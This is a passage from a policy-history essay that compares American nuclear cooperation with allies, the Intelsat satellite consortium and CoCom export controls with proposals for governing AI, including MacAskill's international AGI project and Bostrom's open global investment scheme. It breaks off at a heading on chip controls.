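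This worked on the Germans. West German industry disliked the plan and preferred to deal directly with the Americans and British. The minister for atomic affairs, Franz-Josef Strauss, went to Washington in May 1956 and told officials that without Britain, Euratom would consist of "five blinds and one half-blind", the half-blind being France. He did not get the special arrangement he wanted. *Between Pax Americana and an Pact Atomica*, a study of these negotiations, calls American influence on the West German position "indirect, yet crucial".

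The United States also made a European enrichment plant look like a waste of money. In November 1956 it published low export prices for enriched uranium, the same as American users paid. Some Europeans suspected that the United States would raise these prices once they had no alternative. But the other five governments did not want to pay for a plant that would help France build a bomb, and France decided to build an enrichment plant by itself.

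In the *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958), the United States agreed to lend Euratom up to $135 million of the estimated $350 million cost of new reactors and to sell it up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235. Power reactors would use uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. Euratom could not pass the uranium on without American approval, and nobody could use it for military purposes. In return for these promises, the Europeans could run their own inspections, a right that Skogmar notes the United States never gave another customer. The American head of the new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fought the concession because he feared that other regions would demand the same.

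The reactor programme went badly, but American reactor designs eventually won most of the European market, and they needed enriched fuel. By 1973 the U.S. Congress had raised the limit from 30,000 to 215,000 kilograms and was considering a request for 368,000 more. By then Europeans had begun to look elsewhere for enriched fuel. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to develop enrichment together, and several countries bought enrichment services from the Soviet Union. Cheap American fuel had delayed a European enrichment industry by a decade or more, but had not prevented one.

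### Help for Britain, and a French bomb

Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957, and that October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which alarmed American leaders and made them want more from their allies. In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own. Only Britain qualified. Because an ally had to make progress on its own weapons before it could receive American designs, the rule gave other allies a reason to start weapons programs.

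Under the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958, the United States and Britain exchange secret information to improve each other's "atomic weapon design, development, and fabrication capability", as quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy. The United States also supplies enriched uranium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) describes the agreement as the most comprehensive of its kind the United States has with any country. Until 2024, the part covering transfers of material expired every ten years unless the two governments extended it. In RUSI's *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact* (2024), Malcolm Chalmers of the defence institute welcomed the removal of that limit because a future American government could no longer use renewal as leverage.

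Britain soon depended on the United States for missiles as well. In 1960 it cancelled its own ballistic missile and decided to buy Skybolt, an American missile designed to be launched from bombers. Washington cancelled Skybolt in 1962, which threatened to leave Britain without a modern way to deliver its warheads. At Nassau in December, President Kennedy agreed to sell Prime Minister Macmillan Polaris missiles for British submarines. Britain would make the submarines and warheads, and would assign the force to NATO except when "supreme national interests" were at stake. A British prime minister could order a launch without American permission, but in the long run Britain would need American help to maintain the missiles.

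Kennedy offered Polaris to France on similar terms. President de Gaulle refused in January 1963 and at the same time vetoed Britain's application to join the Common Market, partly because he thought Britain would bring American influence with it. The offer was less useful to France than it looked, because France did not yet have a suitable warhead or a submarine to carry the missile.

French governments had been preparing a bomb since 1954, four years before de Gaulle returned to power, and France tested its first in the Algerian desert in February 1960. De Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. American policy towards the French programme was inconsistent. Washington refused to share weapon designs, but it sold France the tanker aircraft that refuelled its nuclear bombers. In the mid-1960s it blocked the sale of powerful computers that French weapons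 scientists wanted. In 1966 the French government began paying for a national computer industry, which never caught up. In the 1970s American officials secretly began advising French scientists, often by telling them whether they were on the right track.

### Why West Germany went without

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The promise was one of the conditions for rearmament, membership of NATO and the end of the occupation. Skogmar points out that it applied only to manufacture on West German soil and that Adenauer reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed. In 1957 and 1958 West Germany discussed joint nuclear weapons with France and Italy, until de Gaulle ended the talks.

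Euratom tightened the restriction. In November 1956 Adenauer accepted that inspectors would examine the whole West German nuclear industry but only the civilian part of the French one. He accepted this unequal treatment because he wanted the Common Market and good relations with France. Skogmar concludes that Euratom ultimately mattered mainly as a way to check that West Germany had no nuclear weapons.

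The United States had put its own nuclear weapons in West Germany and trained German forces to use some of them, but only an American president could release the warheads. In the early 1960s Washington proposed the Multilateral Force to give allies a larger share in nuclear forces without giving up this control. Crews of mixed nationality would have manned a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, and the United States would have kept a veto on firing the missiles. West Germany was interested, Britain was reluctant and France was hostile. Critics asked what the allies would be paying for if they still couldn't fire the missiles themselves. President Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964. That same year, the United States began a more successful experiment in shared ownership, the satellite organisation Intelsat.

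The allies got consultation instead. According to the National Security Archive, NATO guidelines of 1962 required the United States to consult its allies about using nuclear weapons if there was time, and West Germany got a separate understanding in the late 1960s. From 1967 a Nuclear Planning Group let West German ministers discuss targets and plans, but it gave them no veto.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 formalized the division. It allowed five states to have nuclear weapons, while all others were to renounce them in exchange for access to civilian technology and a vague promise of disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it together, since neither wanted a West German bomb. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and had a common interest in keeping other states from getting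 nuclear weapons. Strauss called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975, while France did not join until 1992.

### Which theory explains the three responses

| | Britain | France | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test of its own bomb | 1952 | 1960 | None |
| American help with weapons | Designs and materials from 1958; missiles after Nassau | Some equipment; secret advice from the 1970s | American warheads under American control |
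| Who could order a launch | British prime minister | French president | Only with American release of the warheads |
| NATO military command | Stayed | Left in 1966 | Stayed |

The version of hegemonic stability theory in which the leader can withhold benefits explains the American offers well. Washington sold fuel cheaply and kept the enrichment process secret. If American fuel cost an ally 10 and its own fuel would have cost 16, building an enrichment plant would have meant paying 6 more for independence. The extra cost was too high for most of Euratom's members in the 1950s. France had a military reason to pay it, but nobody else would share the bill.

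Balance-of-power theory better explains why American allies built nuclear weapons. Waltz expected states to want their own means of survival whatever their allies promised, and both Britain and France built bombs while the United States was protecting them. They were arming against the Soviet Union, but also in case the United States changed its mind about defending them. Until 1958 the two countries behaved in much the same way. West Germany had at least as much reason to want a bomb, since any war would probably have started there, but it did not build one. Other countries especially feared a West German bomb, and West Germany relied on American troops to defend it and on its allies' goodwill to stay accepted in the West.

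Neither theory explains why British and French policies diverged after both failed at Suez. The two countries were of similar size and faced the same enemy. Britain decided never to be at odds with Washington again, while France concluded that it could not rely on Washington. Memories of 1940, when France fell and Britain survived with American supplies, probably mattered. A simpler reason is that the United States made Britain a far better offer. Britain had already shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb when it accepted dependence on the United States, so it gave up less than a country starting from nothing would have. The United States distrusted France, where Communists had held senior posts in the early atomic programme, so France never had the same choice at the same time. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the difference came from French preferences rather than American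 policy.

It is clearer why neither went over to the Soviet side. As Walt argued, the Soviet Union was the more threatening superpower. France also risked little by being difficult, because NATO could hardly defend West Germany without protecting France behind it. France therefore kept much of the benefit of NATO's protection after leaving the military command. In this respect, protection was close to a public good.

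American restraint helped too. When de Gaulle told American forces to leave France in 1966, they left within about a year, and France remained in the alliance. The Soviet Union, by contrast, sent tanks to crush Hungary's attempt to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956. This difference is the best evidence for Lundestad's reading, and it shows why dependence on the United States was easier to accept than dependence on Moscow. The Soviet Union also withdrew its nuclear help from China around 1960, and the two countries became enemies.

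### Where the comparison with AI fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The most common objection to the comparison is that nuclear weapons have one purpose and AI has many. This difference changes the consequences when a leading country withholds the technology. A country without enriched uranium in 1958 could burn coal. A country without good AI models might fall behind in medicine, software and manufacturing at the same time, so it would have more reason to resent being cut off, and the leading country's companies would lose more customers. The leading country would also find it harder to share only the harmless part of the technology. The Euratom agreement could separate power-reactor fuel from bomb material by limiting enrichment, but no comparable measurement of a general AI model separates civilian from military use.

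Private companies also have a much larger role in AI than they had in early nuclear technology. The 1946 Act made the American government the owner of all fissile material in the country and put nuclear information under its control. AI companies own their models, employ the people who know how to make them, and sell access abroad. Washington can restrict those sales, but it has to do so through firms that have their own investors and plans.

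The biggest practical difference between controlling nuclear material and controlling AI is that inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a plant. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and a theft of that amount would leave the plant 25 kilograms short, whereas a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, because they are physical objects and few factories can make the best ones. But they are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and inspectors cannot learn what chips have been computing by counting them. The number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI ability also falls as methods improve, whereas physics limits how little uranium a bomb can use.

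Some researchers think these problems are manageable. One study in Hatz's review argues that AI inspections could become about as reliable as nuclear ones if governments concentrated on chips and developed the technical methods early. Hatz also points out that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, as when the difficulty of copying the IAEA for AI led researchers to look at controlling hardware instead of software. The politics also differ, because the destruction of Hiroshima convinced almost everyone that nuclear weapons were dangerous, while governments have no such agreement about AI.

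The way the United States treated its allies is easier to compare with AI. Selling access to an AI model without handing over the model resembles selling enriched uranium while keeping the enrichment process secret, except that a supplier can cut off access to a model in seconds, whereas a power station can keep fuel in reserve. Samson (2026), in *What Canada Knows About American Power*, notes that Washington already applies export controls to the most powerful models, and asks whether it will see an interest in treating allies differently from adversaries. The United States eventually did so with nuclear secrets for one ally, Britain, which waited more than eleven years and had built its own hydrogen bomb by then.

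## Shared ownership under a leading state: Intelsat and its proposed AI versions

The United States was more willing to share communications satellites with its allies than nuclear secrets. In August 1964 it set up Intelsat with Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to create a single global satellite system. The members jointly funded and owned the satellites and voted on how to run them, while an American company managed the system. Some researchers now propose a similar organisation for AGI.

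### Why Washington shared a system it could have built alone

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a Forethought paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recounts Intelsat's history. The United States had a large lead. COMSAT, the company Congress created in 1962 to build the satellite system, raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other country had signed up. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

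The United States committed itself to a joint satellite system voluntarily, before asking other governments. It was losing the space race at the time. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the race, and one of the answers was a global satellite system. Developing countries would be more impressed by a system they had joined freely than by one the United States had imposed.

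Kennedy's administration also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a network first. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and each ground station needs expensive equipment to track them. A satellite about 22,300 miles up circles the earth as fast as the earth turns, so it stays above one spot. Three of these geostationary satellites can cover nearly everything except the poles, according to *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in the American Journal of International Law.

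The United States could build the satellites alone, but it needed other countries' cooperation to provide the service. A satellite call to Brazil required a ground station in Brazil. It also required a radio frequency, and the international body that allocated frequencies gave every country one vote.

### What the allies could block

*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) reproduces the 1964 treaty. Each member's quota, based on its expected traffic, set its payments and its votes. The United States had 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Britain therefore owed $16.8 million of the initial $200 million budget, and the United States owed $122 million.

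Countries that joined later could receive up to 17 percent between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83 percent of 61, which is 50.6 percent. (MacAskill and Hadshar give the starting share as 60.1 percent, but that would have allowed it to fall below half.)

Most decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast. The United States could make these alone if members with another 8.5 points attended the meeting. Fourteen kinds of decision, including satellite designs, budgets and prices, needed the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members.

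Suppose the United States proposes a design for the global system and all the European members oppose it. Canada, Australia and Japan support it.

| | Points |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 |
| Total in favour | 69.5 |
| Needed at first (61.0 + 12.5) | 73.5 |
| Needed after 60 days (61.0 + 8.5) | 69.5 |

At first the proposal is 4 points short. The Europeans can block it if they stay together, but it would pass if France alone supported it, or if Italy and Switzerland did, with 4.2 points between them. After 60 days the supporters have exactly enough to pass it. To keep blocking it, the Europeans would have to win over Canada, Australia or Japan. Washington had insisted on bringing those three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

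The 60-day rule applied to the design of the global system and to budgets, contracts and launches in the early phases. On other important matters, such as the price of using the satellites, a united Europe could block a decision indefinitely. But the allies could never pass anything that the United States opposed, because together they had only 39 points.

New members weakened the Europeans more than the Americans. If newcomers had held the full 17 percent, the United States could have obtained the extra 12.5 points it needed from them, without any European votes. By 1972 the American share of the capital had fallen to 52 percent, which implies that newcomers already held about 15 percent. Every member knew who would win a vote, though in practice the committee took most decisions unanimously.

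The allies got less of the work than they had hoped. The treaty required Intelsat to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts among members only when bids were comparable. American firms had a head start and won nearly all the work. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), firms outside the United States got none of the contract work on the first generation of satellites, 3 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts free of charge in Intelsat equipment, but the treaty left out rockets, so any member that wanted to launch its own satellite still had to ask the United States.

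### Control handed over on a timetable

The Europeans accepted these terms because the treaty promised a renegotiation. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power. The treaty set January 1970 as the target for permanent arrangements, but the interim rules applied until permanent ones replaced them, so delay suited the United States. The conference to negotiate the permanent arrangements opened in February 1969 and agreed a text in May 1971, after Japan and Australia had proposed a compromise.

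The new treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect on 12 February 1973. The board would have about twenty governors, and no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. A proposal could pass either with two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, however few votes those supporters had. The United States could still deny a proposal two-thirds of the votes. But on a board of twenty, any seventeen governors could approve it anyway, so the United States now needed three other governors to help it block a proposal.

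COMSAT's contract to manage the system would end after six years, and Intelsat's own staff would take over. Members could also set up separate international satellite systems, but they first had to consult Intelsat about technical interference and "significant economic harm" to the global system. Intelsat's findings were only recommendations.

The Soviet Union proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1968 and set it up in 1971, but it stayed small. Most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic, so Moscow had little use for a world network. The competition that hurt Intelsat came from its own members. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and Europe's regional system, Eutelsat, began operating in 1982. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988.

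Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries. It had to charge everyone the same rate, so poor countries got the lower prices too. Rich members lost interest in supporting it, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to court developing countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### Symphonie and Ariane

In June 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build two communications satellites of their own, called Symphonie, while remaining in Intelsat. The CIA thought they wanted to catch up with American technology and win a larger share of Intelsat's contracts. France also hoped to carry calls and television to French-speaking Africa. By 1970 the expected cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million. The first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973, partly because the two governments had promised each other equal shares of the work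 and kept having to reassign it.

This hedging had some effect before either satellite flew. The non-American share of contracts rose to somewhere between 28 and 37 percent for Intelsat's fourth generation. The CIA also credits pressure from Symphonie's backers, other Europeans and Japan for Intelsat's acceptance of regional systems.

Symphonie still needed a rocket. Since 1965 American policy had ruled out help that would significantly encourage foreign communications satellites outside Intelsat. In October 1968 NASA offered to launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides agreed it was experimental. The French and Germans took this to mean the United States would not launch a commercial version.

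The United States changed its launch terms while Europe was deciding what to build. In October 1970 a senior State Department official wrote that the United States would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat's members found against it. Europeans understood that a rejection would take a two-thirds majority. In February 1971 he wrote that two-thirds would instead have to vote in favour. Intelsat had 77 members with one vote each, so if all of them voted, Europe now needed 52 supporters rather than 26. The new treaty made Intelsat's opinion advisory, but a country without its own rocket could not ignore that opinion if the United States treated it as binding.

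Europe's rocket, Europa II, failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. On 31 July 1973, ministers from ten European countries approved a replacement, later named Ariane. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, the manufacturer's history, traces the decision to an American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". Airbus's *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* also describes a "catch" that influenced European space programmes for years.

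These accounts oversimplify the story. The two governments accepted the American conditions in June 1974, almost a year after the decision to build Ariane, and the satellites went into orbit in December 1974 and August 1975. France had wanted an independent launcher for years, and the failure of Europa II had left Europe without one. The American terms mattered because they undermined the case against building a new launcher. Since 1966 Britain had argued that relying on American rockets made more sense than paying for a European one. That argument held only if the United States would launch whatever Europe wanted to put into orbit. By the 1990s Ariane was launching most of the world's commercial satellites.

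### Decline or success?

The United States' share of the vote in Intelsat fell from 61 percent in 1964 to a maximum of 40 percent in 1973, but it got most of what it had wanted. Intelsat chose geostationary satellites and covered the whole world by 1969, two years later than planned but in time to broadcast the moon landing. It had a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for over a decade, and many developing countries joined. By the time the United States gave up control, the members had already made the choices it cared about most. The outcome looks more like American success than decline, and by 1984 the United States no longer wanted to protect Intelsat from competition.

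Intelsat fits better than nuclear technology with Ikenberry's account of why a leader accepts limits. The United States expected its lead to shrink, so it gave up later control, which it would probably have lost anyway, in exchange for quick agreement and early control. By contrast, it kept rockets under its own control, with no date for sharing them, and ended up with a competitor. The two cases aren't perfectly comparable, since rockets also had obvious military uses and France might have built its own whatever the United States did.

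A state whose lead is shrinking gives up little by promising to hand over control later. But if Davidson is right that a lead in AI could compound, control would become more valuable over time, and the leading state would have more reason to break its promise when the handover was due.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar offer Intelsat as a model in case governments decide to build AGI together, though they do not claim that governments should. They present it alongside the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and CERN, and they include Intelsat because AGI, like satellite communications, would probably have mainly commercial uses. They recommend starting with a few allies under interim terms, because Intelsat took only two years to set up this way. They also think a joint project could steer the technology, for example by funding safe uses of AI and prohibiting dangerous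 ones, much as Intelsat steered satellite communications by choosing geostationary satellites.

MacAskill sets out a detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Five of the nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their place in the chip supply chain.

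| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | MacAskill's AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, never below 50.6% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 for some after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes, or all governors but three | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| American veto | Yes | Only with three other governors | Yes |
| Who does the work | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff from 1979 | AI companies under contract |
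| Separate systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation | No frontier training outside the project |

The other eight founders would together hold 15 percent of the shares. A further 10 percent would go to all countries that followed the rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. The United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Releasing a model, or deciding what values to train into it, would need the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four could block it.

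The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out this second test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision by itself.

Besides votes, MacAskill proposes safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project once it has AGI. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and give each founder a part of every model, so that nobody could decrypt one without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. But if each founder could use the switches alone, any of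 the nine governments, or a hacker who got into one of them, could stop the project.

### Shares instead of votes between governments

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different arrangement called open global investment. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide would buy their shares. The host country, presumably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom suggests that a single foreign country might own up to perhaps 20 percent.

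He argues that property rights already have courts and powerful defenders behind them, whereas a new international body would have neither. Wealthy and influential shareholders would have a personal reason to resist a government takeover. The arrangement could also start quickly, because today's companies already come fairly close to it.

Bostrom compares the fairness of share ownership with that of an American government project, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If 4.2 percent of the world's people, the population of the United States, shared a project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He puts the figure for share ownership worldwide at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Share ownership is therefore slightly fairer by this measure, but the advantage concerns income more than control.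 Bostrom's illustration includes shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, so a few shareholders could hold most of the votes even if many people owned shares.

### How far AGI resembles satellites

MacAskill and Hadshar discuss several ways in which the comparison might fail, including the difference in the value of the technologies. They put the satellite communications market at around $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. They argue that this makes agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth having. That holds when governments sign, but larger gains also make leaving more tempting. Suppose the project produced benefits worth 1,000 and the United States was entitled to 520 of them. If it could seize the project and keep 800, only the shutdown switches and the fear of retaliation would deter it. Even after Intelsat succeeded,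 the United States needed other countries' ground stations, but a country with AGI might not need its partners in the same way.

The government hosting Bostrom's companies would face the same temptation. Influential American shareholders might prevent an outright seizure, but the government could buy them off and shut out the foreign shareholders, who would then have to rely on American courts.

Military use is a harder problem. Intelsat largely avoided it because armed forces built separate satellites, and the 1971 treaty exempted systems built solely for national security. A capable AI model could serve both an army and a bank, so the members of a joint project would be sharing a military asset. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting membership, perhaps to the Five Eyes. But that would exclude the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany, whose chip industries give them the strongest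 claim to membership. Under Bostrom's scheme, the American government could still restrict exports of the strongest models. A foreign shareholder would keep receiving dividends, but when export controls shut down Fable 5, it would have lost access along with everyone else.

Private ownership also makes an Intelsat for AGI more difficult. COMSAT was a new company with no existing business to protect, and the government controlled the rockets. AI companies already own their models, and MacAskill's project would have to stop them from training frontier models independently. In return, it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, and sell shares to large companies. The firm that won the contract might accept this, but the others would have strong reason to fight the plan in Congress. Bostrom's proposal has a clear advantage here, because the companies could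 carry on much as they are.

The allies are in a stronger position than they were in 1964. Europe had no substitute for American satellites then, but the United States now depends on Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory chips and Taiwanese factories. This should win the allies better terms, although hard bargaining could slow the talks. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it more likely that China will join later, so the supplier with perhaps the most bargaining power would have no founder's vote. Open investment gives suppliers no special role, only the same right to buy shares as anyone else.

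### Why a leader or an ally might refuse

An American government could reasonably doubt that it would gain much from a joint project, since it can already buy chips and hire foreign researchers without giving other governments a switch that turns off its data centres. MacAskill himself worries that such a project might be too bureaucratic and fall behind competitors. He answers that it would let countries share costs, secure the supply of chips and reassure talented people who don't want one country to control AGI.

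He also lists threats that allies could make if the United States tried to proceed alone. They could withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI or build a joint AI programme of their own. He admits that much of this is far from current politics, but thinks it would become plausible if governments believed that superintelligence was close. But American leaders who believed this would also see more value in sole control. Whether they shared control would depend on how much damage the allies could do, and how soon.

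An ally might refuse to join because it would be paying for a project in which the United States made most of the decisions. France would have more reason to object because it isn't among the nine founders. The ban on outside training would be an even stronger reason to refuse. France and West Germany improved their terms in Intelsat by funding their own satellite programme, Symphonie, while they were still members. A country that joined MacAskill's project would have to give up any comparable AI programme as soon as it signed.

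## Withholding technology from rivals: CoCom and the AI chip controls

For years the United States was the only Western country that could launch a large communications satellite, so it could decide by itself whether its allies had one. Keeping technology from a rival is harder when several countries make it, because the rival needs only one willing seller.

Suppose the United States and two allies all make a machine that a rival wants. A country that was the only seller would earn 12. If nobody sells, the rival stays weaker, which is worth 30 to the United States and 6 to each ally. An ally that breaks the ban earns 12 and loses 6, for a net gain of 6. To keep the ban, the United States has to pay each ally more than 6, threaten it with a loss of more than 6, or persuade it that the rival is more dangerous than it thought.

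Washington can afford this, because paying both allies costs a little over 12 and its own lost sales cost at most another 12, which together is less than 30. But a large state can't supply a ban alone, as it can many other public goods, because a single seller can undo it. The ban also becomes harder to maintain as it succeeds, because the rival will pay more when fewer sellers remain.

### How CoCom worked

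The main Western attempt to solve this problem was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies founded in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its satellites. Its members came to include Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They met in secret and had no binding treaty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* calls the arrangement a gentlemen's understanding.

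CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could keep an item off the lists by objecting. But once an item was listed, a company needed an exception to sell it, and any member could veto the exception. The United States used this veto more than any other member.

In CoCom's early years, the allies could hardly refuse Washington. In 1949 American economic and military aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe was worth only about $1.8 billion. CoCom's unanimity rule caused no trouble at first, when the allies depended on this aid (Bown 2023). In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end aid to any country that sold banned goods. By 1955, however, trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid. Re-export rules gave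 Washington leverage for longer, because foreign companies that bought controlled American equipment or components needed American permission to resell them to a communist country.

In *Economic Containment*, a history of CoCom, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues that American strength does not explain CoCom's record well. Presidents never cut off aid under the Battle Act, because they feared splitting NATO. In the early 1950s Washington wanted to weaken the whole Soviet economy, but its allies would agree to withhold only goods with a fairly direct military use, and in 1954 the United States accepted much shorter lists of restricted goods. In Mastanduno's account, CoCom worked best when Washington kept the lists credible and followed the rules itself. It worked badly in the 1970s, when the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member. After the Soviet Union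 invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington persuaded the other members to stop allowing exceptions for Soviet buyers, according to a study by the US National Academies.

### Three disputes

After China entered the Korean War, the allies agreed to restrict trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. By 1957 they could sell around 200 items to Moscow but not to Beijing. Britain objected that the stricter list made British exporters lose orders without denying China much, because China could get the goods through the Soviet Union. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would drop the list, and most other members followed. The United States kept its own complete embargo until 1971.

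Washington did not retaliate, although only six months earlier it had used pressure on the pound to force Britain out of Suez. President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw little advantage in the stricter list for China. CoCom survived the quarrel, and its members continued to control the goods on the ordinary lists. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* nevertheless overstates allied agreement in 1957 when it credits the United States with maintaining consensus on China throughout the Cold War.

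The dispute of 1982 was more serious. Western European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, and some of their turbines used technology licensed from General Electric. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American licences. CoCom had never agreed to the ban, and the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union.

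Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies, and France ordered the subsidiary of a Texan firm to deliver its compressors. Washington penalized companies that complied with their own governments, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November in return for little more than joint studies of East-West trade. Mastanduno noted in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (1990) that American officials generally wanted broader restrictions than the Europeans did. The United States had let its allies set their own policy in 1957, but in 1982 it tried to overrule them by law. It failed because it was asking them to bear most of the cost of a policy they opposed.

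In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, two companies cheated on CoCom's export controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controllers. Everyone agreed that CoCom banned such machines, but the companies told their governments that they were exporting simpler ones. The main sale was worth about $17 million, far less than the cost of finding quieter submarines.

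When the story became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan and Norway tightened their enforcement. Congress later banned imports from the two firms responsible for three years. The threat of losing access to the American market was very effective, but only after the machines had reached the Soviet Union.

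*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) draws two lessons from CoCom for the current controls on China. Control regimes expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect, and CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from getting important technologies. CoCom did not always expand, however, since the allies forced it to shorten its lists in the 1950s. The Soviet Union obtained many Western machines and designs but remained years behind in computing, partly because of its own economic system, which makes CoCom's effect hard to judge. CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet collapse. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's exports.

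### Power over the hubs of a network

CoCom worked by getting governments to agree. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described "weaponized interdependence", a form of power that requires less agreement. Companies often send their business through a few hubs, because a hub becomes more useful as more people join it. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off.

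One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the American government obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to receive payment for its oil. Iran had alternatives in theory, but nearly all the banks it wanted to deal with were on SWIFT.

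Cutting a country off from a hub gives others a reason to build substitutes. Suppose a country would lose 50 if it lost access, and a substitute would cost 3 a year. If the country sees a 2 percent chance of losing access each year, its expected annual loss is 1, and it does nothing. If seeing a neighbour cut off raises its estimate to 10 percent, its expected loss rises to 5, and the substitute is worth having. Once the substitute exists, the country will probably keep it even if the hub's owner cuts nobody off for years. Russia and China have both built their own payment-messaging systems since 2014, though SWIFT still carries far more traffic.

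Chipmaking has hubs too. Since 2020 American law has covered chips made anywhere for the Chinese company Huawei if the factory uses American technology, software or equipment. Every leading factory does, so Washington could stop TSMC in Taiwan from making Huawei's chips. Legally this resembles the failed pipeline sanctions of 1982, but the turbine-makers in that case already had the technology they needed to finish their orders. A chip factory can't defy Washington for long because it needs a steady supply of American parts, software and servicing.

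### The chip controls and the allies

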